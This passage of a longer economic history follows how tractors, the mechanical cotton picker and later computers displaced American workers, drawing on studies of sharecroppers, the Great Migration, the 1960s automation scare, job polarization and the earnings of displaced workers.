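American farmers owned about 1,000 tractors in 1910, 920,000 in 1930 and 4.7 million in 1960. Over the same fifty years, their horses and mules fell from about 24 million to 3 million. The first tractors could plough a field or pull a grain harvester but could not pass between rows of growing corn or cotton. International Harvester solved this in the mid-1920s with the Farmall, a tractor with high clearance and narrow front wheels. Daniel Gross argues in *Scale Versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2017) that tractors spread quickly in the jobs they could do, but their total numbers grew slowly because those jobs were few at first.

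A wheat farmer who bought a tractor usually dismissed a hired man or two, or took over a neighbour's land. In the cotton South the tractor could displace whole families, because landlords there divided their land among tenants. A share tenant owned mules and tools and paid the landlord part of the crop, while a sharecropper owned almost nothing, worked with the landlord's mules and usually kept half the crop. The agricultural censuses counted about 776,000 sharecroppers in 1930 and 541,000 in 1940, a fall of 30 percent.

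Tractors alone cannot explain why this happened in the 1930s, since landlords could have bought them earlier. Warren Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, notes that informed observers in the 1920s did not expect landlords to replace their tenants until someone built a mechanical cotton picker. Picking took far more labour than ploughing, so a landlord who ploughed by tractor still needed every family in the autumn, and the surest way to have them was to keep them all year.

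The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, part of the New Deal, changed this calculation by paying landowners to take land out of cotton. A hypothetical landlord has 400 acres, farmed by twenty families with 20 acres each. The government pays him to leave 160 acres idle, and twelve families can pick the rest. Many people in the nearby town are looking for work because of the Depression, so he can hire pickers by the day for two months. He buys a tractor, evicts all twenty families and keeps the whole crop and the whole government payment.

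Landlords who displaced their tenants broke their government contracts, which forbade it. *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013) tests statistically how far landlords complied, and finds that the cotton programme played a significant part in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, as well as Black managing tenants, who had run their farms more independently. Whatley also blames the programme, together with the Depression. Payments made land more valuable without giving tenants a secure share, and unemployment made pickers easy to find. It makes little sense to assign separate percentages of the blame to tractors and payments, because each made the other more profitable for landlords.

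### The cotton picker

Inventors had tried to build a cotton picker for about a century. Angus Campbell of Chicago took his machine south every year for twenty years after 1889, but Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* quotes one observer as saying the cotton it picked "ain't clean enough for a dog to lie on". John Rust and his brother Mack demonstrated a better machine in Mississippi in 1936, and people immediately feared it would put millions out of work. According to Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention*, the *Jackson Daily News* said the machine should be driven out of the fields and sunk in the Mississippi River. The Rusts' machine never sold well, and farmers could not readily buy a picker until more than ten years after the demonstration.

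On 2 October 1944, several hundred people went to the Hopson plantation near Clarksdale, Mississippi, to watch eight International Harvester machines pick 62 bales of cotton in a day. WKNO's *International Harvester Cotton Picker* (2014), a public broadcaster's short history, reports that a skilled worker could pick 20 pounds an hour and a machine up to 1,000. Hopson had mechanized the rest of the work too. Time's *Cotton Milestone* describes a flamethrower that burned off weeds between the rows and a dust dropped from an aeroplane to strip the leaves before harvest. The machines picked a dirtier grade of cotton, but the savings in wages more than made up for it.

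International Harvester began commercial production of its mechanical cotton picker in April 1948. *Better Opportunities or Worse* (Grove and Heinicke 2003) compares the costs of machine and hand picking in the years that followed. The machine costs include losses from cotton that the machine dropped or dirtied, and the hand-picking costs include recruitment, transport, housing and meals as well as wages. The table converts these estimates to 1960 dollars per 500-pound bale. The adoption dates come from *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove 2008).

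| Region | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 | 10% picked by machine | 90% picked by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West (Arizona, California, New Mexico) | $34.50 | $65.50 | $16.50 | $52.50 | 1951 | 1962 |
| Delta (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri) | $47.00 | $59.00 | $28.00 | $38.50 | 1953 | 1967 |
| Southeast (Alabama, Georgia, the Carolinas, Tennessee) | $55.50 | $53.50 | $40.00 | $42.50 | 1960 | 1969 |

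Cost explains the order in which the regions adopted the cotton picker. Western growers had large, flat, dry fields and could run a picker four times as many hours a season as southern growers. In the Southeast, hand picking was still cheaper in most years until 1960, and once that changed, growers there switched faster than anyone else. Heinicke and Grove doubt the claim, made by some southerners, that the delay came from southern customs such as paternalism, in which planters felt bound to find work for their own tenants. The Delta and the Southeast had similar customs and similarly poor schools, yet the Delta started seven years earlier.

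In the Delta, machine picking was already $12 a bale cheaper than hand picking in 1949, but most planters waited to switch. Until the late 1950s they still needed workers in early summer to thin and weed the young cotton by hand, so they had less reason to replace them at the autumn harvest. Some also let their workforce shrink by attrition. The 50,000-acre Lee Wilson plantation in Arkansas bought its first mechanical pickers more than ten years after Hopson did. Chemical weedkillers eventually removed the need for hand labour in the summer.

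Nationally, the mechanical cotton picker took about 16 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, against an average of 41 years in a survey of 265 technologies cited by Heinicke and Grove. Olmstead and Rhode found in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the tractor took much longer to spread than the picker. Between 1949 and 1964, the amount of cotton picked by hand fell by more than 9 percent a year. Retirement could absorb most of the decline in English hand bootmaking, which was under 2 percent a year, but it could not absorb most of the decline in hand picking.

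### Push or pull

About six million Black Americans left the South during the Great Migration, between 1910 and 1970, mostly for northern and western cities. Many had picked cotton. If the mechanical cotton picker pushed them out, it caused one of the largest displacements of workers on record. If they left for better jobs and planters then bought machines to replace them, the claim that displaced workers find comparable work looks much stronger.

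People who were there disagreed about whether machines had displaced farm workers. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a Mississippi farm, recalled the arrival of mechanical cotton pickers: "That was the time we was told to leave the farm." Planters told researchers in 1954 that "not one person has been displaced by machines on this plantation".

Wages can help distinguish pickers leaving on their own from machines displacing them. Suppose planters in a county hire 1,000 pickers at $3 per hundred pounds, and the number later falls to 600. If 400 pickers left for Chicago, the planters would have to offer more, perhaps $3.50, to keep the rest. If the planters bought machines and needed only 600 pickers, people would compete for the remaining work and the rate would fall, perhaps to $2.50.

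Piece rates for picking fell by 31 percent in real terms between 1949 and 1964, which suggests that machines pushed pickers out of work. Peterson and Kislev (1981), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, object that workers cared about pay per hour. New fertilizers had made the crop denser, so pickers dragged their sacks a shorter distance for each pound and could fill them faster. Hourly farm wages in the cotton states rose from 89 cents in the early 1950s to 98 cents in the early 1960s, at 1969 prices. But the official surveys did not record pickers' hourly earnings, so Peterson and Kislev had to assume that they rose at the same rate as other farm wages.

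Both sides then estimated how far growers' demand for pickers and workers' supply of labour had each shifted in 12 states. Peterson and Kislev's 1981 paper attributes the entire net change to outside wages. Their published article, *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (1986), attributes 79 percent to outside wages and 21 percent to cheaper machines. Grove and Heinicke attribute half or more of the fall in hand picking to cheaper machines and at most 26 percent to outside wages.

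The disagreement turns largely on one number. When machines get cheaper, growers want fewer pickers at any given wage, and when factories pay more, fewer people want to pick. The effects on the amount picked by hand are:

Effect of cheaper machines = fall in demand × s / (s + d)

Effect of higher outside wages = fall in supply × d / (s + d)

Here s measures how strongly workers respond to picking pay and d how strongly growers respond to it. If growers hardly respond (d is near zero), they hire the number they need whatever it costs, so the departure of workers raises wages and barely changes the harvest. Nearly all of the decline must then come from the growers' side. Grove and Heinicke put s at 0.19, but their estimate of d depends on whether heavier crops made growers want more pickers:

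| | Heavier crops raise growers' demand | Heavier crops affect only workers |
|---|---|---|
| d, growers' response to pay | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Yearly fall in hand picking due to cheaper machines | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| Yearly fall due to higher outside wages | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Share of total fall due to machines | 47% | 10% |
| Share of total fall due to outside wages | 4% | 26% |

Peterson and Kislev's published model has the form in the right-hand column. Using that form, Grove and Heinicke get nearly the same result, about three parts pull to one part push. The left-hand column is more plausible, since a grower with twice as much cotton in the field surely needs more people to pick it. Grove and Heinicke's data are also better. For the years before 1949, when almost nobody could buy a mechanical picker, Peterson and Kislev extrapolated machine costs from the cost of harvesting wheat.

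Grove and Heinicke's own figures are shaky too. Neither estimate of d is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a simpler version of their model, higher factory wages appear to increase hand picking slightly, which makes no sense. They suspect this is because factory wages and cotton yields were both highest in the West, which makes their effects hard to separate.

They also identify a cause that Peterson and Kislev left out. From 1956 to 1958 a federal programme called the Soil Bank paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton, which reduced the need for workers, as federal payments to landowners had in the 1930s. In 1958 it idled 4.9 million acres, equal to 29 percent of the cotton land in 1956. Hand picking fell more than one and a half times as fast in the Soil Bank years as in an average year.

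All these estimates concern cotton rather than people, and the timing of the Great Migration suggests a different answer for each decade. About one and a half million Black southerners left in the 1940s, when machines picked almost none of the crop. Wartime factories drew most of them, and their departure made machines more attractive. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu found the same sequence after the Mississippi flood of 1927, when Black families left the flooded counties and landowners there then mechanized faster than their neighbours. After 1950 the mechanical picker caused much more of the migration, but still at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s, by an estimate of Heinicke's that Grove and Heinicke cite.

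### The migrants, their children and the places they left

No study follows cotton pickers from the field to their next job as Cockriel followed shoemakers. By Peterson and Kislev's figures, an hour of farm work in Alabama in 1949 paid 62 cents and an hour of factory work paid $1.75, both at 1969 prices. But newcomers could expect to earn less than the average factory wage, and few migrants went straight from a farm to a factory. Many spent years in a southern town first.

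To study an earlier wave of migration, the economists William Collins and Marianne Wanamaker linked census records of Black men between 1910 and 1930. Men who went north gained a great deal, and most of the gain came from the move itself rather than from more capable men being the ones who left. This is good evidence about people who chose to leave before the mechanical cotton picker arrived, but weaker evidence about a family that a planter told to leave in 1958, when northern cities were losing factory jobs and the gap between Black and white unemployment was widening.

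The children did less well than their parents might have hoped. Ellora Derenoncourt, an economist at Princeton, compared northern cities that received many Black migrants between 1940 and 1970 with northern cities that received few. Black children who later grew up in the cities with many migrants earned less as adults than Black children from similar families in the other cities. White families had moved out of the cities with many migrants, and those cities had spent more on police. Derenoncourt estimates that the migration's effect on these cities explains 27 percent of today's gap in upward mobility between Black and white people in the urban North. She compared only northern cities, so the children may still have been better off than they would have been in Mississippi.

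The workers who stayed are the hardest to trace. Migration tended to take people with more schooling and better prospects, so machines would have hurt the remaining workers most. Grove and Heinicke note that the old cotton belt still contains some of the deepest rural poverty in the country. Coahoma County, where the crowd watched Hopson's machines, had about 48,000 people in 1940 and about 21,000 in 2020. Mechanization was complete there half a century ago, so the lasting loss is a case of hysteresis.

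The cotton picker helped Black southerners by giving southern landowners less reason to oppose federal welfare programmes and civil rights. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that landowners had used their power in Congress to block welfare because workers who depended on them for credit, housing and protection were cheap and seldom left. Once machines did the picking, landowners had less need of such workers. Segregation was falling for many other reasons, so it is easier to argue that landowners' motives changed than to show how large the effect was.

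### Who received the help

Farm machinery led to government protection, which fits the prediction that politics settles into reform. That protection has lasted longer than almost any other response to a technology. Payments to landowners began in 1933. The Supreme Court struck down the first law in 1936, but Congress replaced it, and limits on cotton acreage continued until after the mechanical picker had taken over. In 2025, Congress raised the guaranteed prices for cotton and other crops.

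The payments went to farmers with enough land to qualify. Macmillan's *Casualties in the Countryside*, an extract from a history textbook, quotes one of them, a white farmer in North Carolina who declared, "I stand for the New Deal and Roosevelt". Sharecroppers protested, through a tenants' union founded in Arkansas in 1934, that the payments enriched the big owners. Macmillan's *The American Promise* includes the testimony of a Black sharecropper who received $75 a year from the subsidies and explained that the politicians, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords. Most Black southerners could not vote, so the people the programme hurt most could not punish politicians for it at the polls.

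The federal government also helped pay for the machines. A 1946 law doubled federal funding for agricultural research, and government scientists bred cotton plants that suited the machines and developed the chemicals that replaced hand weeding. Growers got this help free, while displaced pickers got almost no help, as Grove and Heinicke point out. Proposals to retrain or relocate the pickers failed, although from 1962 the government had a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Congress left farm workers out of unemployment insurance in 1935 and covered those on large farms only from 1978, about six years after machines had begun picking the whole American cotton crop.

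## Computers at work, 1960 to 2010

Many of the families who left the cotton fields in the 1950s reached northern cities as factory work there was getting scarcer. According to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of a national commission, American factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War in 1953. Many people blamed automation, a word they used for both self-regulating machinery and the first computers, and expected unemployment to keep rising. Instead, it fell sharply. Computers later displaced a great many workers, but mostly after 1980, long after the scare had ended.

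### The automation scare

The automation scare grew out of a recession. Between June 1959 and May 1961 the American unemployment rate rose from 5.0 to 7.1 percent. In February 1961 *Time* ran an article headed "The Automation Jobless", parts of which the economist Timothy Taylor reprints on the blog Conversable Economist (2014). One expert in the article ranked automation as the country's second most important problem, after peace. The article warned that the new industries had few jobs for unskilled people and that machines were starting to replace office workers too.

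Most experts who testified to Congress in 1955 and 1960 expected no mass layoffs. *MDTA*, Kremen's Labor Department history of the law that followed, quotes one of them, Walter Buckingham of the Georgia Institute of Technology: "the worker displaced is not fired. He is the one who is not hired." English bootmaking had shrunk in much the same way.

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers over four years. The Manpower Development and Training Act passed the House by 354 votes to 62, and Kennedy signed it in March 1962. It offered unemployed people up to 52 weeks of training. Congress dropped a plan to pay for them to move to places with more jobs.

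In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The committee (1964) argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited goods with fewer and fewer people. By its count, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62 through its own efforts. It predicted that "no significant job creation will take place in the private sector" in the coming years, and thought a permanent jobless class was already forming. Because it expected that wages would no longer reach everyone, it wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

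Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. Watson took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. The commission rejected the memorandum's diagnosis. "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work", it wrote, and it blamed the high unemployment on weak demand.

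The commission reasoned that if each worker produces more every year and the number of workers also grows, total output has to grow by roughly the sum of the two rates to keep unemployment steady. A shorter working year reduces the growth required. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 percent a year, about 0.4 points less than required. After 1960 it grew by more than 4.5 percent a year and unemployment fell. The commission pictured workers standing in a queue, with those employers found most attractive at the front. Technology and schooling affected a person's place in the queue, while demand determined how far down it employers hired.

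The yearly unemployment rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?*:

| Year | Event | Prediction | Unemployment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Kennedy proposes retraining | Several hundred thousand workers need new skills | 6.7% |
| 1964 | *The Triple Revolution* | Almost no new private jobs; a permanent jobless class | 5.2% |
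| 1966 | Commission reports | No sharp break in technology within ten years | 3.8% |
| 1969 | | | 3.5% |

The memorandum's job forecast was badly wrong. Private employers added about 13 million jobs between 1964 and 1975. The committee had also expected little improvement in Black unemployment, but the rate for non-white workers fell from 9.8 percent in 1964 to 6.4 percent in 1969. The 1969 rate was still about twice the white rate, and Black unemployment reached 19.5 percent in 1983.

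Unemployment was only 4.0 percent in 2000, when military spending was about 3 percent of the economy, so low unemployment did not depend on military spending as high as in the 1960s. The memorandum had argued that military and space spending, then a tenth of the economy, was propping up employment, and a defender could say that the Vietnam War kept unemployment down. The commission credited the 1964 tax cut and expected the war to lower unemployment further.

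The commission's own forecasts did better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected for it that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) found that this figure was about 3 percent too high. The projection had assumed 3 percent unemployment, but a deep recession pushed the rate to 8.5 percent in 1975. The bureau expected clerical jobs to grow by 51 percent from 1960 to 1975, and they grew by 57 percent. It expected jobs for machine operators and labourers to grow by 18 percent, and they grew by 11 percent.

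The scare does not fit well with the claim that fear comes early and fades as a technology spreads. The fear faded because jobs became plentiful, not because people had grown used to computers. In Census Bureau surveys cited by Esposito and Zhang, 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, twenty years after the memorandum. The share was 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003.

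### What became of the policies

The 1962 law was meant for displaced workers. Mullin (2022), in *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training*, recounts that unemployment soon dropped below 4 percent and officials shifted the training to people who had never been ready for a competitive job. Women in the programme trained mostly for clerical work, which computers were about to transform.

The commission had recommended a minimum income for every family and public jobs for people whom no one else would hire. It disagreed with *The Triple Revolution* about the cause of unemployment, but its position on income was close to the memorandum's. In 1970 the House passed President Richard Nixon's version of an income floor, but the Senate did not. A 1973 law that replaced the 1962 act did create public jobs, which became the largest part of the law. Congress ended most of them in 1982. Mullin reports that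 federal spending on training and employment programmes peaked above 0.4 percent of the economy in the 1970s and was around 0.1 percent in the 2010s.

This history only weakly supports the claim that politics settles into reform. Congress acted while the technology was new, but it had cut back help for displaced workers by the time computers reached most workplaces. Van Horn (2018), in *Technology-driven Worker Dislocation*, finds no sustained large programme for workers displaced by technology since the 1962 act.

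### Routine tasks and the missing middle

Economists had no good account of which jobs computers threatened until David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published one in 2003. They began from what a computer could do at the time, which was to follow instructions that a programmer had written out in full. They called a task routine if people could reduce it to such instructions. A task can be routine and still require care and training, as bookkeeping does. Driving a lorry through traffic takes less schooling, but nobody then knew how to write down the rules for it. Autor, Levy and Murnane sorted tasks into four groups:

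| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work | Calculating, record-keeping: computers replace people | Diagnosing, persuading, managing: computers make people more productive |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace people | Cleaning, driving: computers have little effect |

To test this, they combined census and survey data from 1960 to 1998 with Labor Department ratings of the demands of each occupation. Routine work declined faster and non-routine mental work grew faster in industries that computerized faster, including within occupations and among workers with the same schooling. They estimated that these shifts explained 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same. For example, a government careers guide from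 the 1970s described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties. By 2000, the guide described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

Many clerks and machine operators earned middling wages, so replacing routine work reduced the number of jobs in the middle. Autor and David Dorn worked out the consequences in a 2013 article:

1. Computing gets cheaper, so employers pay less for routine work and hire fewer people to do it.
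2. Highly educated workers gain, because cheap calculation and record-keeping make their own work more valuable.
3. Workers without a college education leave offices and factories for service jobs such as cooking, cleaning and caring for the sick, which computers cannot do.
4. Demand for those services holds up as incomes rise, which keeps service wages from collapsing. Employment grows at the top and the bottom, a pattern known as job polarization.

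Suppose a town has 100 workers. Thirty do service work at $10 an hour, fifty are clerks and machine operators at $20, and twenty are managers and professionals at $40. Computers eliminate ten of the $20 jobs, and the town gains six service jobs and four professional ones. Average pay rises from $21.00 to $21.20. But if six former clerks took the service jobs, their pay has halved, and the four new professionals may be graduates who have just moved in.

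Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1980 and 2005. In areas where routine work was more common in 1980, employers adopted computers faster, more of the less educated workers moved into service occupations, and wages grew faster at the top and bottom of the pay scale. The amount of routine work in an area in 1980 might have reflected a temporary local boom, so they also predicted it from the area's industries in 1950, and the results held. Nationally, the share of working hours in service occupations rose by about 30 percent over the period.

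Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, objected that middle-paid occupations had been losing ground since the 1950s, well before most offices had computers. They also noted that much of the growth in wage inequality was between people in the same occupation. The comparison of local areas partly addresses the timing objection, because a national trend cannot explain why places with more routine work changed faster. It does not address the wage objection, and polarization is better established as an explanation of which jobs disappeared than of why pay became so unequal.

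Much of the shrinkage came from reduced hiring. Autor and Dorn had found in an earlier article that the workforce of shrinking middle-paid occupations got older because young people stopped entering them. Buckingham's remark about the worker who is not hired described this cohort replacement well.

### Clerks and accountants

Segal's example of a happy transition was accounting, which employed more people at better pay fifteen years after the first popular spreadsheet. Allen Sneider, an accountant and the first registered owner of VisiCalc, told a public radio programme carried by WFAE (2015) that the prototype left him "flabbergasted". The spreadsheet did in seconds what had taken a person a whole day, and many bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost their jobs to it.

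The number of accountants rose. When a client could see the effect of a price rise or a new loan within minutes, it was worth paying someone to test many more such changes. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* repeats the totals from the same programme, *Planet Money*. Compared with 1980, VisiCalc's first full year on sale, the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants.

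Segal is therefore right that the total rose, by 200,000. But American employment as a whole grew by about half between 1980 and 2015. Clerks and accountants together must have numbered more than 400,000 in 1980, because 400,000 clerks' jobs were later lost, so an extra 200,000 jobs was growth of less than half. Accounting work must have become a smaller share of American employment.

The figures also count jobs, not people. Accountants generally need a degree and bookkeeping clerks did not, so a 45-year-old clerk could not easily become one of the 600,000 new accountants. Most of them were probably graduates who had never been clerks. Judging by these figures, the spreadsheet seems to have helped college-educated entrants and hurt clerks, although nobody has traced the clerks individually.

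Office work as a whole took a long time to shrink. *Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982) lists secretaries among the 20 occupations that provided nearly half of American job growth between 1972 and 1980. Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that bank tellers and cashiers had gained many more jobs by 1980 than the BLS had projected, despite talk of a "cashless society". BLS economists then expected computers to hold clerical growth to 11 percent between 1984 and 1995, but it reached 21 percent. *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections* (Veneri, 1997) attributes part of the error to large clerical occupations that grew faster than expected.

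The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) correctly projected that the number of typists would fall, but Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997) report in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* that employers cut more typists than it had projected. Of the 348 occupations Rosenthal could check, 80 shrank between 1984 and 1995 although the bureau had projected growth. He suspected that its analysts had been reluctant to project declines.

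The heavy losses came more than fifty years after *Time* warned that machines threatened office work. Between 2016 and 2021 the United States lost more than 2 million office and administrative jobs, with financial clerks and secretaries hit hardest, according to The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work* (2022). The pandemic accounts for some of these losses.

### What displaced workers lost

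Three studies follow the earnings of people after technology undermined their work. Their results differ mostly because they look at different groups.

Per-Anders Edin and colleagues (2023) studied Swedish workers who were 25 to 36 in 1985 and followed their earnings to 2013. They used American career handbooks to identify occupations that had shrunk drastically since the mid-1980s, then compared Swedes who had started in those occupations with similar Swedes who had started in others. Sweden's records include school results and, for men, military enlistment test results. These matter because less able workers might have been more likely to choose the occupations that later declined.

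People who had started in a declining occupation earned 2 to 5 percent less over the 28 years, a loss of between half a year's and one and a half years' pay. They earned less when they worked and spent more time unemployed or in retraining. The lowest earners in each declining occupation lost 8 to 11 percent, or between two and three years' pay. Cockriel estimated a similar loss for the American shoemakers most exposed to the McKay stitcher, using a very different method.

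Braxton and Taska (2023) measured how much more often employers in each occupation asked for computer and software skills in 2017 than in 2007, and combined this with a government survey of Americans who had lost a job in the previous three years. Workers from occupations with a sharper rise in computer requirements suffered larger drops in pay. The researchers attribute 45 percent of the average loss of earnings after losing a job to technological change. Employers were still hiring in the old occupations but wanted skills that the displaced workers did not have, so these workers moved to occupations that still used their old skills and paid less.

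The Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels looked at a longer period. Lichtenberg (2026) reports their findings in the *Fortune* article *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. They used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. They counted people as displaced by technology if the job they lost was in one of the occupations that technology was shrinking fastest that decade.

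- People displaced by technology took about a month longer to find work than other people who had lost jobs, and their pay on returning fell by over 3 percent more.
- Over the ten years after the loss, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.
- Young, college-educated and urban workers had losses about half as large as other workers displaced by technology.
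- Those who lost a job between the ages of 25 and 35 bought homes later, built up less wealth and were less likely to be married.
- In a recession, the gap in time out of work between them and other displaced workers widened by about three more weeks.

A weakness of the method is that some people in a shrinking occupation lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to technology, such as their employer's bankruptcy. Including them would tend to blur the difference between the groups.

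Edin's average loss for Sweden is much smaller than Goldman's for the United States, but both can be right, because Edin's group includes everyone who started in a declining occupation, and most of them were never laid off. If a quarter of the workers in an occupation lose their jobs and earn 12 percent less afterwards, while the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 3 percent. Sweden also spends much more on retraining and has a narrower range of wages, so a Swede who changes occupation probably loses less pay.

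All three studies found that people lost money mainly by leaving their line of work for something worse, or by staying on as it declined. The two American studies also found that technology made losing a job considerably more expensive. Half of the 10-point gap in the Goldman study is the difference between workers displaced by technology and other displaced workers. That share is close to Braxton and Taska's 45 percent, though the two figures measure different things.

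The evidence on retraining is less consistent. In the Goldman study, people who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 points more wage growth over the decade. But they had chosen to enrol, and may have been more determined or employable than those who did not. A 2016 research survey by the economists Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith, which Mullin cites, concluded that the main federal programme of the 2000s helped adults in general but appeared to do displaced workers more harm than good. One possible reason is that people lose earnings while they train.

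These studies show that the claim that displaced workers find comparable work is false for people who lost their jobs to technology and nearly true for the average Swede in a declining occupation. They leave part of the claim untested because each starts with people who already had jobs, which excludes those who would have become clerks or typists but were never hired.

### Where the new jobs came from

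New work did appear, and researchers can count it using the Census Bureau's indexes of job titles. The bureau's staff use these lists to code people's answers to the question about occupation, and the bureau adds new titles as they turn up. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2024) compared successive editions and estimated that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals the share was 74 percent. The new titles include wind turbine technician and conference planner.

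This is the best evidence for the optimists' point that forecasts based on existing jobs leave out the jobs to come. But 78 years is almost two working lives, and the estimate shows nothing about who got the new jobs. A new title can also describe old work, and the count depends on when the bureau revises its list. Esposito and Zhang set out the estimates by decade beside those of the economist Jeffrey Lin, who used a different baseline for each period:

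| Year | Workers in titles added in the previous decade, Autor and colleagues | Same, Lin |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | | 8.5% |
| 1990 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 2000 | 11.4% | 4.4% |

Autor's figures show a surge in new work in the 1990s as computers spread through offices, while Lin's show a fall of almost half. The long-run total is therefore more certain than any claim about when most of the jobs created by computers appeared.

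Autor and colleagues also found that the kind of new work changed. From 1940 to 1980 it was mostly in middle-paid factory and office occupations. After 1980 it was mostly in highly paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. They used the texts of patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from those that add to what its workers can produce. Automation reduced demand for labour more strongly in the four decades after 1980 than in the four before, but inventions that added to workers' output did not increase it more strongly. A typist displaced in 1985 therefore had fewer new middle-paid occupations to move into than a telephone operator displaced in 1930.

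Esposito and Zhang use Census data to study job creation by new firms, comparing employers that existed before 1978 with those that first hired people in 1978 or later. Employment in the older firms fell by 5.7 million over the next twenty years. The newer firms had 45.7 million workers by 1998, or 42.4 percent of all payroll jobs. Firms that started in any given year together kept about 80 percent of their initial employment after five years, because growth at the survivors replaced many of the jobs lost at firms that closed.

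This count is fairly reliable, but it does not show that computers created the jobs. It also includes new restaurants and clinics, and some firms close and others open in any twenty-year period. The data start in the late 1970s, so we cannot compare them with an earlier period.

To get closer to the effect of technology, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries by how many patents there were for automating the work their employees did. In the more exposed industries, the older firms soon fell behind. By 1982, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had lost an extra 5 percent of its 1978 employment at older firms, with a standard error of 1.8 points. By 1998 the estimates were much less certain:

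| Effect of greater exposure by 1998, in points of 1978 employment | Estimate | Standard error | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms operating before 1977 | −9.4 | 6.6 | −22 to +3 |
| Firms founded from 1977 | +5.9 | 7.2 | −8 to +20 |

The evidence for an early loss at older firms is strong, but the later gain at new firms, which would support the stage models, could easily be zero. When Esposito and Zhang measured exposure by the amount of routine mental work in an industry, the effects on both groups of firms were small and uncertain. Both authors are affiliated with micro1, which recruits people to train and test AI models and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Esposito is also at Northeastern University.

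The new jobs did not bring broad wage growth within forty years of the first commercial microprocessor, which Intel announced in 1971. By the Census Bureau's figures, the median American man in full-time, year-round work earned about the same in 2010 as in 1973 after inflation, while the median woman earned about a third more. Output per hour roughly doubled over the same years. Computers were only one cause of this gap, along with weaker unions and competition from imports. As with Engels' pause, the size of the gap depends on the price index, and some indexes show higher wage growth. But on any of the usual measures, ordinary men's wages grew far more slowly than output.

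### The golden age that kept moving

In Perez's scheme, slow and uneven gains should give way to a golden age after the turning point. The computer age is the only surge for which she has had to forecast the turning point and what follows, because she described the other four long after they ended.

| Date | Where Perez placed the turning point | The golden age |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The dot-com crash | Next, if governments make the right choices |
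| 2012 | From 2007 | Not yet begun |
| 2019 | The present, compared to the 1930s | Still to come |
| 2025 | The present | One of two possible outcomes |

Carlota Perez's 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, came out when many investors had written off the internet. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, credits her with arguing that the dot-com crash was a normal stage and that the technology would keep spreading. It did, and by 2021 more than four billion people were online. After the financial crisis, Perez extended the turning point to include the Great Recession. In June 2013 she gave a talk titled "Ushering in the Golden Era in the Information Age".

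In March 2019, Perez replied on Twitter to an argument about her theory, "I see the present as the 1930s", adding that there had been two frenzies and no golden age yet. She dates the start of the American golden age of mass production to around 1943, which is thirteen years after 1930 and four years after 1939. Counting the same intervals from 2019 would put the start of the next golden age between 2023 and 2032. She later suggested that the Covid-19 pandemic might end the long turning point, as the Second World War had ended the previous one.

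Thompson used the same theory but thought that the golden age might have been the two decades after the dot-com crash, with Apple, Google and Amazon as its established giants, and that it was now ending. He said he was not sure. The model is not much help in dating the present, because two careful readers could use it to place the same year before the golden age and near its end.

Carlota Perez's *Videos of Lectures and Panels* shows that she was still using the idea of a turning point in June 2025, when she gave a talk called "The World Is at a Turning Point". The subtitle offered a choice between long conflict and a golden age. Counting from 2007, that turning point had lasted eighteen years, while none of the earlier ones on her chart lasted more than fourteen.

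Perez has always made the golden age depend on what governments do. In a 2019 podcast she said that they needed to "tilt the playing field" towards green investment, as post-war governments had tilted it towards suburban housing. This condition is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because whenever the golden age fails to arrive she can say that governments have not yet done their part. A reader of the 2002 book who planned for a golden age within ten years would have been wrong, because that decade brought the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

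## Industrial robots, declining places and votes, 1990 to 2020

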